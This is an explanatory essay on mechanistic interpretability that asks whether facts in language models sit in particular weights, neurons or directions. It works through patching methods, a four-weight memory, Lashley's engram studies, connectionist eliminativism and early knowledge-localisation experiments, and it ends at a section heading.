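# Explaining Neural Networks by System-Level Patterns or by Locating the Responsible Part

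## What does it mean to say that a model keeps a fact somewhere?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It does this through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, whose results depend on numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random weights and use an algorithm to adjust them slightly after every guess, so that the correct next word becomes slightly more likely. After trillions of guesses, the network can complete sentences about Paris, but no design document explains how it does so.

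Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Researchers in the field often ask which weight, neuron or circuit (a connected set of parts that together carry out one computation) holds a given fact or produces a given behaviour. Some researchers think this question is badly framed because, in their view, knowledge belongs to the whole network. Others reply that they have found particular parts and tested them. But the two sides can mean different things by "holds", and understanding why requires some knowledge of how a network works.

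### One sentence through a transformer

A competent model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The standard design for such models is the transformer, which first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models cut text differently. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for looking inside large models. The transformer then looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, with hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

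From there on, every token position has a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream: the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added to it so far. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which the layers pass results to each other, and each layer updates it by addition. If *x* is the vector at one position, then one layer does this:

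new *x* = *x* + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block)

GPT-3 does it 96 times in a row.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the current stream. One set of weights determines where the information comes from, and another determines what gets copied. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model predicts the next word at the last position, "of", but that token by itself contains nothing about towers, so one head, or several in sequence, must bring the relevant information over from the position of "Tower".

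The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

output = *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + *n*₃*v*₃ + …, where *n*ᵤ = *g*(*x* · *k*ᵤ)

Each neuron *u* has a vector of input weights *k*ᵤ, which acts as a pattern detector, and a vector of output weights *v*ᵤ, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern matched. The function *g* is fixed and nonlinear. For example, a neuron's pattern might be "Eiffel Tower" and its output vector might push towards "Paris", though much of the dispute is about whether real networks are ever this simple. Current models vary the details, but the outline above still fits them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and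 colleagues, 2026) lists the common changes (an extra gate inside the MLP block, a different way of encoding word order).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(Paris) = exp(*s*_Paris) / Σ exp(*s*_w), summed over all tokens *w*

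Because the stream is a sum, the score for "Paris" is also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one term for the starting vector, one for each head and one for each MLP block. Each term counts only what a component adds directly to the final score, so the largest term need not come from the component that holds the fact. A late head with a large "Paris" term may be passing on something that an early MLP block wrote at the position of "Tower". That early contribution has no direct term because the score is computed at a different position.

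### Weights persist and activations do not

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, so overwriting a weight changes all later runs. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes one particular prompt, including the vectors in the residual stream, the attention scores, and the neuron outputs *n*ᵤ. Overwriting an activation changes only that run, because activations are gone when the run ends.

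Lincroft and colleagues stress that a run can draw only on the weights and the text of the prompt. The prompt never mentions Paris, so if the model keeps the fact anywhere between runs, it keeps it in the weights. But the standard tests mostly operate on activations, so they show where information about Paris appears or passes through during a run. Identifying the responsible weights takes a further inference, which can go wrong in many ways.

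### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. For the running example, a researcher would feed the model many sentences about landmarks, record the stream at the landmark's last token in some layer, train the classifier to predict the city, and test it on landmarks left out of training. A linear probe looks for a direction, a fixed combination of many activations treated as a single quantity. High accuracy means the city can be read from the stream at that point, but not that anything downstream uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never uses.

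A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that might work by recognising individual words and predicting the category as a by-product. A landmark probe could likewise learn that places with French-looking names tend to be in Paris. A powerful enough classifier may also learn the task while relying little on the network, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend comparisons such as retraining it on scrambled labels.

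The logit lens is a relative of the probe that needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. When Lincroft and colleagues apply it to the Eiffel Tower prompt in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Some information about the location is evidently present well before the final layer, and at a position where the model isn't yet predicting a city.

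Ablation goes further than reading. The researcher removes or neutralises a part, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many texts, and sees what the model can no longer do. If the model stops answering "Paris", the part mattered, but the result doesn't show what it contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations behind a prompt like this one carry several pieces of information at once, such as that the text is English, which landmark it names, and that the sentence states a location. Losing any of these could spoil the answer. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and setting a component's activations to it can put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces.

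Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an important part, because other components sometimes compensate when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite measurements by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the part was unused.

Activation patching is more controlled. It copies activations from one run into another and checks which of the copies change the output. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it on exactly this sentence:

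1. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. They run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. They run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 they replace the vector at the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the saved vector from "Tower".

The model now answers "Paris". One vector, at one layer and one position, is enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. This is a much stronger result than a successful probe, but Lincroft and colleagues say that a single patch does not show that the information is stored only there, or that the same site would matter for another pair of prompts. Because of the running total, the vector at layer 20 also includes the output of every earlier layer. Patching it therefore shows that the tower's location had arrived by then, but not which earlier weights supplied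 it.

The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying the "Paris" activations into the "Rome" run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the answer, while copying "Rome" activations into the "Paris" run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, replacing one of them doesn't change the output, so the necessity test misses both. If the answer needs both components, restoring only one doesn't recover it, so the sufficiency test misses them.

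The results of patching also depend on how the prompts differ. Swapping the landmark finds the components that process the landmark. Swapping "city" for "country" would find those that select the attribute, and translating the prompt into French would find those that track the language. Patching doesn't detect components that work the same way on all the prompts, however important they are.

Reading and intervening can give very different results in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with patching in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object positions very well, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. These are vision models on a narrow task, so we can't assume that facts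 about Paris would show the same pattern across layers. But because both mismatches occur, neither test can replace the other.

### Three claims in one word

"The fact is located here" can thus mean at least three things. The names below come from an August 2026 survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and are best treated as useful labels rather than settled terms.

Representational localisation is the claim that the information can be read from a small, specified part of the network. The stronger form also requires the rest of the network, or other parts of the same size, to be clearly less informative. Causal localisation is the claim that intervening on a small part changes the behaviour in the expected way without broadly damaging the model. Editable localisation is the claim that changing the weights in a small region changes the knowledge. For example, after an edit that moves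 the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model must answer "Rome" for the original sentence and its paraphrases, but still place the Louvre in Paris. Stricter tests also check whether the model now gives Italy as the tower's country.

The first can be true without the second. Suppose that by the middle layers some head has copied the city from the position of "Tower" to the position of "of". The vector at "Tower" may still contain "Paris" in a form any probe could read, but a researcher could overwrite that vector in a late layer without changing the output, because no later head copies anything from it.

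That head's attention scores make it draw on "Tower" rather than on "The". Flattening them makes the answer wrong, so there is causal localisation. But a probe can't read "Paris" from these scores if they are the same for the Colosseum. The weights that produce the scores would also be a poor place to edit the tower's location to Rome, since the same weights serve every other landmark.

For the remaining case, suppose an editor adjusts a late MLP block so that it strongly pushes any stream containing an Eiffel Tower pattern towards "Rome". The edit could work even if the block had previously contributed nothing to "Paris". This example is invented, but in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could change facts by editing weights away from the locations that localisation methods identified.

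### Small compared with what?

All three definitions depend on the word "small", which has no meaning until someone specifies a unit and the maximum number of units allowed. If the whole network were allowed, every fact would count as localised.

Depending on the unit chosen, the claimed location of a fact can vary in size by many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. For a stream of 10,000 dimensions, that makes 40,000 neurons, each with 10,000 input weights and 10,000 output weights, or 800 million weights. Saying that a fact sits in one such block therefore means only that it sits somewhere among 800 million weights. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) examine the much stronger claim that a fact sits in a few "knowledge neurons", and suspect that it is too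 rigid. Evidence that a fact sits in a block would give very little support to this stronger claim.

A single direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so it counts as one unit if we count directions and 40,000 if we count neurons. Some parts of a network have no natural units to count. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the residual stream's whole coordinate system, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another. Neurons are a more natural choice because the nonlinear function *g* acts on each of them separately. But networks may also use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A fact could then look scattered in one set of units and compact in another.

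A usable claim has to be more specific than "the model keeps this fact in layer 20". An example would be "on these prompts, replacing this one vector at this layer changes the answer from 'Rome' to 'Paris', and replacing other single vectors does not". It also helps to report how the effect grows as more neurons are replaced. If replacing ten neurons has almost no effect and replacing ten thousand has the full effect, then saying only that "a subset of neurons" controls the fact is true but rather misleading.

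### Wholes and parts

The other side of the dispute needs two more terms. A system-level property is a property of the network as a whole that no single component has. A network's average error over a large body of text is one, since an individual weight doesn't have an error rate. Weak emergence is the case where a property of the whole follows from the parts but is hard to predict or describe in terms of them. A traffic jam that creeps backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards is a standard sort of example. (Strong emergence, where the parts would not fix the property even in principle, can be left out of it: anyone with the weights and the prompt can calculate every probability the network outputs.)

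A fact can be distributed across a model without being weakly emergent. If ten thousand neurons each add a small push towards "Paris", the fact is distributed, but the description "add up the pushes" is short and complete. Weak emergence also requires that no such manageable description in terms of the parts exists.

One position is that a network's knowledge and behaviour are mostly of this second sort. Each component takes part in a great many facts at once, and what it contributes to any of them depends on what the others are doing, so no single component holds the Eiffel Tower's location. A complete account of the components would be about as unwieldy as the network itself. On this view, researchers should look for patterns, meaning quantities that summarise many components together, and judge them by whether they predict what the network does and what happens when someone intervenes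 on it.

The other position is that networks can be taken apart. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the programme as reverse engineering, in which researchers decompose the network, work out what each piece does, and then test the description. Its defenders cite cases where altering a part changed the network's behaviour as they had predicted. They need not think that neurons, heads or layers are the right pieces, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide along those lines. On this view, a fact may look spread across the network only because researchers have not yet found the right units, and a pattern across the whole network is still produced by some mechanism.

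## Why might it be wrong to ask which weight holds a fact?

Training stores every fact in the same set of weights. When the training text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the algorithm adjusts almost all of them slightly, and when the next text is a soup recipe, it adjusts the same ones again. Nothing in the procedure reserves a weight for one fact or rewards the network for storing a fact in one place. By the end of training, each weight is a compromise between a huge number of facts. On this view, asking which weight holds the Eiffel Tower's location is the same sort of mistake as asking which resident of a town holds its average age.

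The argument from distributed storage combines several claims that are hard to separate in a network with billions of weights. A memory with only four weights shows the same effect and is small enough to check by hand.

### A memory with four weights

An associative memory stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, and returns the value when it receives the key. This one stores two facts:

fact 1: key *k*₁ = (1, 1), value *v*₁ = (3, 1)

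fact 2: key *k*₂ = (1, −1), value *v*₂ = (1, 3)

We can let *k*₁ stand for the Eiffel Tower and *v*₁ for Paris, and let *k*₂ stand for the Colosseum and *v*₂ for Rome. The whole memory is one matrix, with the top row first:

*W* = [[2, 1], [2, −1]]

To look up a fact, multiply each row by the key, number by number, and add up the results:

*Wk*₁ = (2×1 + 1×1, 2×1 − 1×1) = (3, 1)

*Wk*₂ = (2×1 − 1×1, 2×1 + 1×1) = (1, 3)

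So the memory recalls both facts exactly. Now suppose a researcher wants to know which weight holds fact 1, and sets the weights to zero one at a time:

| Weight set to zero | Fact 1 (correct: 3, 1) | Fact 2 (correct: 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| top left | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| top right | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| bottom left | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| bottom right | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

Deleting any weight damages both facts. Changing a weight by some other amount also affects both answers, because neither key contains a zero.

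The way *W* is built shows why. Storing a single fact means multiplying each number in the value by each number in the key, then dividing by the key's squared length (2 for both keys). Fact 1 gives [[1.5, 1.5], [0.5, 0.5]], fact 2 gives [[0.5, −0.5], [1.5, −1.5]], and *W* is their sum. The 2 in the top left corner is 1.5 from fact 1 plus 0.5 from fact 2, but nobody could work out that split from the 2 alone.

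Fact 1 can be changed without affecting fact 2, even though storage is distributed. Adding the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 0]] to *W* gives [[3, 2], [2, −1]], which returns (5, 1) for *k*₁ and still returns (1, 3) for *k*₂.

This works because the added matrix turns any input (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁ + *x*₂, 0). It responds only to the sum of the two input numbers, which is 2 for *k*₁ and 0 for *k*₂. That sum is a direction. A matrix like this, whose rows are all multiples of one row, has rank one. For any new value *v*\*, the edit to fact 1 is:

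change in *W* = (*v*\* − *v*₁) *k*₁ᵀ / (*k*₁ · *k*₁)

Only the top row changes in the example because only the first number of the value changes. Changing the value to (5, 3) would add 1 to all four weights and still leave fact 2 unchanged. The fact has a precise direction, although no single weight holds it.

We can also describe the input by two new quantities, *a* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and *b* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2. The same memory then computes *a* × *v*₁ + *b* × *v*₂, and its matrix becomes [[3, 1], [1, 3]], with one fact in each column. Zeroing the left column erases fact 1 and nothing else. The memory hasn't changed, and it looked distributed only because of the coordinates we first used.

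It is much less clear how far this carries over to a language model. The edit to fact 1 leaves fact 2 unchanged because their keys are at right angles, and two dimensions have no room for a third key at right angles to both. For the key (1, 0), for example, the original memory returns (2, 2), the average of the two stored values, and the edit changes that to (3, 2). If a model stores more facts than its vectors have dimensions, some keys must overlap, and editing one fact can change others. An MLP block also has a nonlinear function between its keys and its values, so the contributions of different facts needn't simply add up. Researchers have made rank-one edits to real language models, and how much those edits change other facts is an experimental question.

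### Lashley's rats and the engram

The dispute is much older than language models. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent more than thirty years looking for the engram, the lasting physical change in the brain that stores a memory. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) describes his typical experiment. He trained rats over many days to run a maze for a reward, cut out pieces of cortex of various sizes from various places, and put the rats back in the maze. The more cortex he had removed, the worse they remembered the route, but which part he had removed didn't seem to matter.

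Lashley named both halves of this result, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definitions. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to take over functions lost with the destroyed parts. Mass action means that performance declines in proportion to the extent of the injury. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he argued against assigning definite functions to tiny areas or single cells. By 1950, when he published "In Search of the Engram", he had concluded that no isolated connection between inputs and outputs could be the memory trace.

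But Lashley's position was more moderate than its reputation. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he held that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex, so a memory could still belong to one area and not another. Lashley and Wiley also report in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some abilities depended on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way, while others declined gradually with the size of the injury.

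The maze results may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. Josselyn and Tonegawa point out that a rat can solve a well-learned maze by several strategies. Suppose it can use sight, touch, or memory for a sequence of turns, and that each depends on a different part of the brain. A small lesion anywhere removes at most one strategy, and the rat falls back on the others, while a large lesion removes several. Lashley would then have found that the size of a lesion mattered and its location didn't, even though every strategy had a definite location. Ablation in neural networks can mislead in the same way when other components compensate. Josselyn and Tonegawa add that Lashley may have looked in the wrong region for this kind of memory.

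Lashley's lesions had never tied a memory to specific neurons, but later researchers had finer tools. Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to make a small, random set of neurons in the lateral amygdala of mice more excitable, and so more likely to help store the next memory. The mice then learned that a tone came with a shock. When the researchers killed those neurons, the mice behaved at the next tone as if the memory were gone. They could still learn a new fear, so the region as a whole still worked, and killing a similar number of other neurons there didn't disrupt the memory.

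Tonegawa and colleagues tried to produce a memory rather than remove one. While a mouse received shocks in one box, they tagged the active neurons in part of its hippocampus so that light could later switch them on. The mouse later froze when the light came on in a different box, where it had never been shocked. Mice didn't freeze if the researchers had silenced a downstream region during training, which suggests that the light revived something learned and didn't just trigger a reflex.

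In another experiment, researchers trained mice by shocking them in a box, then gave them a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The next day the mice barely froze in the box, which would ordinarily mean they had forgotten the shocks. But switching on the tagged neurons with light brought the fear back, even eight days after training. Something about the memory had survived, although natural cues could no longer trigger it.

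This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can be both necessary for recalling a memory and sufficient to bring it back. But Josselyn and Tonegawa think a single experience probably leaves connected groups of engram cells in many brain regions, and that one cell may serve several memories, so the evidence doesn't support the idea of one cell for one memory. The lasting change also seems to lie at least partly in the synapses, the closest thing in a brain to a network's weights, because a stronger memory involves more of the synapses between engram cells but not more cells. The experiments show which neurons to activate to bring the memory back, but not how the synapses encode its content, which Josselyn and Tonegawa list as an open question.

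### Sixteen propositions and no place for any of them

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon took the argument from distributed storage further than Lashley had. They asked what would follow for the ordinary idea of belief if human memory worked like a connectionist network, which stores information in the strengths of the connections between simple units. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan calls theirs the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist.

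Ramsey and colleagues start from how people normally talk about beliefs. People might say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and ordinary psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one he used. On this view, beliefs are separate states with a meaning, and each can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity.

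Then they built a network that seems to violate it. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, with 68 connection weights and 5 other adjustable numbers called biases. They trained it to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), each coded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Many of the network's weights, biases and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

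Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, but they could find nothing in those differences corresponding to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues say that all networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe.

I don't think the comparison between A and B can bear much weight.

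A and B were trained separately, and separately trained networks can have very different weights even when they have learned exactly the same things. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections rearranges many of the weights but doesn't change any of the network's answers. So we'd expect widespread differences between A and B whether or not the seventeenth proposition is stored in its own place.

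The claim that the networks have nothing in common is also hard to establish by looking at their weights. In the four-weight memory, a matrix stores fact 1 exactly when its top row adds up to 3 and its bottom row adds up to 1. Infinitely many matrices share this short, exact property, though most of them look nothing alike. The property depends on several weights together. Further investigation would be needed to show whether a trained nonlinear network has an equally short condition for "Dogs have fur."

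One objection to Ramsey and colleagues, suggested by Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins among others, is that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), and each proposition has its own. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people go on believing things when they aren't thinking about them, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes that input. Their reply depends on the difference between lasting weights and temporary activations, and it seems right about storage.

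Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed something like a repair, in which the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all these dispositions at once, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one was active in producing a given answer while another was idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues worry most about the objection that the network might store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addressing scheme could delete that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out such a scheme in their networks and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic.

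The four-weight memory does have such a scheme. Given the mixed input (3, 1), which is 2*k*₁ + *k*₂, it returns (7, 5), which is 2*v*₁ + *v*₂. Fact 1 contributed (6, 2) and fact 2 contributed (1, 3). When the input is *k*₁ alone, fact 2 contributes nothing. So the question of which stored fact was active has a definite answer, even though every weight took part in the calculation. This shows that the conclusion Ramsey and colleagues draw doesn't follow merely from the fact that every weight helps to store many propositions, though it doesn't refute their claim about Network A, which is nonlinear.

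Network A also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though its training set included neither sentence. A list of stored sentences would not do this. Asking where the network stored "Cats have legs" is odd, because its answer came from weights that training had fitted to other propositions.

### The chess program that wants its queen out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example from conventional software. A chess programmer complained that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is useful because an opponent who accepts it can plan to chase the queen around the board. But the program contains no line about bringing the queen out early. It might, for example, score positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks many squares, so early queen moves would tend to score higher.

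Dennett distinguished explicit representation, where some part of the system stands for the thing it represents, from tacit representation, where the system just behaves appropriately. He also argued that not everything can be explicit. If a chess player needs an internal statement of how knights move, something must apply that statement to the board. If applying a statement always took a further statement, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must act without one.

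Lewis Smith, who researches language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has used this distinction to argue against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. This is roughly the view that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each standing for something a person could understand, so that a long enough list of them would describe the network completely. Smith accepts that researchers have found many such directions, but he doubts that everything a network has learned must have one.

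Smith's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and chooses moves with the help of a search through possible continuations. Some of its judgements about a position can be read from its neural network, but if it prefers one move to another because of the result of a very deep search, the reason may not be found in any part smaller than the whole system. Smith also points out that finding a direction often postpones the explanation. If a model has a direction for Arabic text, we still need to know whether the model computes it by simply checking for Arabic letters or, very differently, by responding to Arabic grammar. He later wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis was wrong, and that the field had largely moved away from it.

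But a tacit tendency can still have a local cause. In the chess example above, deleting the score for attacked squares might well stop the program from bringing its queen out early. That score would then be responsible for the tendency, and a programmer could find and change it, even though no part of the program means "get the queen out early". In the terms used earlier, there would be causal and perhaps editable localisation without any explicit representation to read.

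Tacit representation also seems to explain some kinds of knowledge better than others. A style of play can follow from general rules that serve other purposes, and "Cats have legs" can follow from what a network has learned about similar animals. The location of the Eiffel Tower is more arbitrary. What a model has learned about other things might make France a good guess, but it is hard to see how the model could get such details right for thousands of obscure landmarks unless training had recorded them in the weights in some form. Dennett's example is therefore a stronger objection to locating a skill or a goal than to locating a fact.

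### The Donkey Kong transistor

A part may hold nothing specific to a behaviour even when removing it destroys only that behaviour. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this on a machine that engineers understand completely. The study applied standard neuroscience methods to a software simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation covers all 3,510 transistors and ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

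"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which transistors were removed one at a time from a simulated processor to see whether it could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, and some of these transistors were needed by a single game. A researcher who studied the chip like a brain might mistakenly conclude that one of them was specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

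Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. The game is a list of instructions that the processor reads from memory. A transistor might matter to only one of the three games because only that game happened to use a certain operation while starting up. Another game that used the same operation would need the transistor too, so the apparent specialisation would probably disappear if more games were tested.

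The ablation result is correct as a causal claim about these three games, but a game failing without a transistor doesn't show that the transistor holds that game. An experimenter could easily make the same mistake with a language model. If removing a component stops the model from recalling only one of three tested facts, the component might hold that fact, or it might do some general job that recalling the other two didn't require.

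The experiment doesn't support explaining systems by their overall patterns, though. Jonas and Kording tried that as well. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, the rhythms resembled those of real brains, but they were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six summary signals, some of these tracked the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were accurate, but they didn't get Jonas and Kording much closer to knowing how the processor computes.

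Engineers explain a processor in terms of parts larger than transistors. One module fetches an instruction, another decodes it, a third does the arithmetic, and registers keep the intermediate results. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. The task would then have matched what the chip's parts do.

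### Three different conclusions

"It is wrong to ask which weight holds a fact" can mean that no single weight holds it, that no small part of the network holds it, or that the question has no answer. People who accept the argument from distributed storage often switch between these claims, even though the claims require quite different premises.

To conclude that no single weight holds a fact, one needs to show that recalling the fact takes several weights and that each of those weights also affects other facts. The four-weight memory meets both conditions, and so does Network A as Ramsey and colleagues describe it. A large language model almost certainly meets them too, given how training works. Few defenders of localisation would disagree, since they mostly look for units larger than a single weight.

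The claim that no small part holds the fact is true only if the fact stays scattered whatever units one uses, including groups of neurons and directions. It also needs a limit on what counts as small. The fact may not stay scattered in all units. In the four-weight memory, fact 1 involves all four weights but only one input direction. Someone could insist that only weights count as parts, but would then have to explain why a direction that lets researchers change one fact without changing the other doesn't count. A failed search for a small part is some evidence that none holds the fact, but only if the search would have found such a part if it existed. Lashley's maze experiments probably didn't meet that standard.

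The question has no answer only if the fact is not a separate item in the network. Ramsey and colleagues take this view of Network A when they say that no single proposition has a causal role of its own, and Dennett's chess program shows how a system can have a tendency that no part of it represents. If the fact were merely spread across the weights, the question would still have an answer, "all over the network."

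This last conclusion is hard to defend in full for an arbitrary fact. The weights and the prompt determine what a network predicts, so if two networks of the same design output "Paris" and "Rome" for the same prompt, their weights must differ somewhere. One can ask which differences are enough to change the output, and whether they change anything else. Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts in places that localisation methods hadn't picked out, so there may be many such differences, in different parts of the network. The question "which weights hold the fact?" would then have several answers, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

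## What happened when researchers looked for the place of a fact?

The best-known searches for the place of a fact date from 2021 to 2024 and used models with at most about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But later work still uses their methods, and much of the case for and against localisation still depends on their results.

### Four neurons per fact

BERT is an early transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for the MLP neurons that produced "Dublin". Their version of BERT has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers, so they had 36,864 candidates.

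They scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value *w* in small steps and adding up the effect of each step on the probability *P* of the correct answer:

score = *w* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αw*) d*α* = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0)

The score is roughly how much probability the correct answer would lose if someone ablated that neuron. Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact. They reasoned that a neuron for syntax or for a particular word would score highly on only some of the wordings.

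The search left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons also responded to sentences from the web that the search hadn't used. Their average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin (with "Dublin" hidden), but 0.019 for sentences chosen only because they mentioned Ireland.

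Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the figure of four isn't a discovery. The 29% drop is also less striking than it looks, because the method picked neurons by how much zeroing them would lower the probability of the correct answer. Most of that probability remained even after all of a fact's neurons were zeroed.

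Dai and colleagues also tried a harder test, rewriting a fact. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the output weights of the fact's neurons and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never worked. The chosen neurons clearly had something to do with the fact, but editing them failed about two-thirds of the time.

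### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

A year later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked the question about whole layers. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second landmark:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
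2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They repeated the third step for each position and layer, on 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there.

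Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which mattered at the subject's last token. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When they restored a clean vector in a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state, the clean vector lost its effect. So the middle MLP blocks seemed to perform a necessary computation on the subject, rather than just pass along what earlier layers had computed.

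From this they proposed that the middle MLP blocks retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any given fact equally well, so they had already given up the idea that a fact has one proper layer.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

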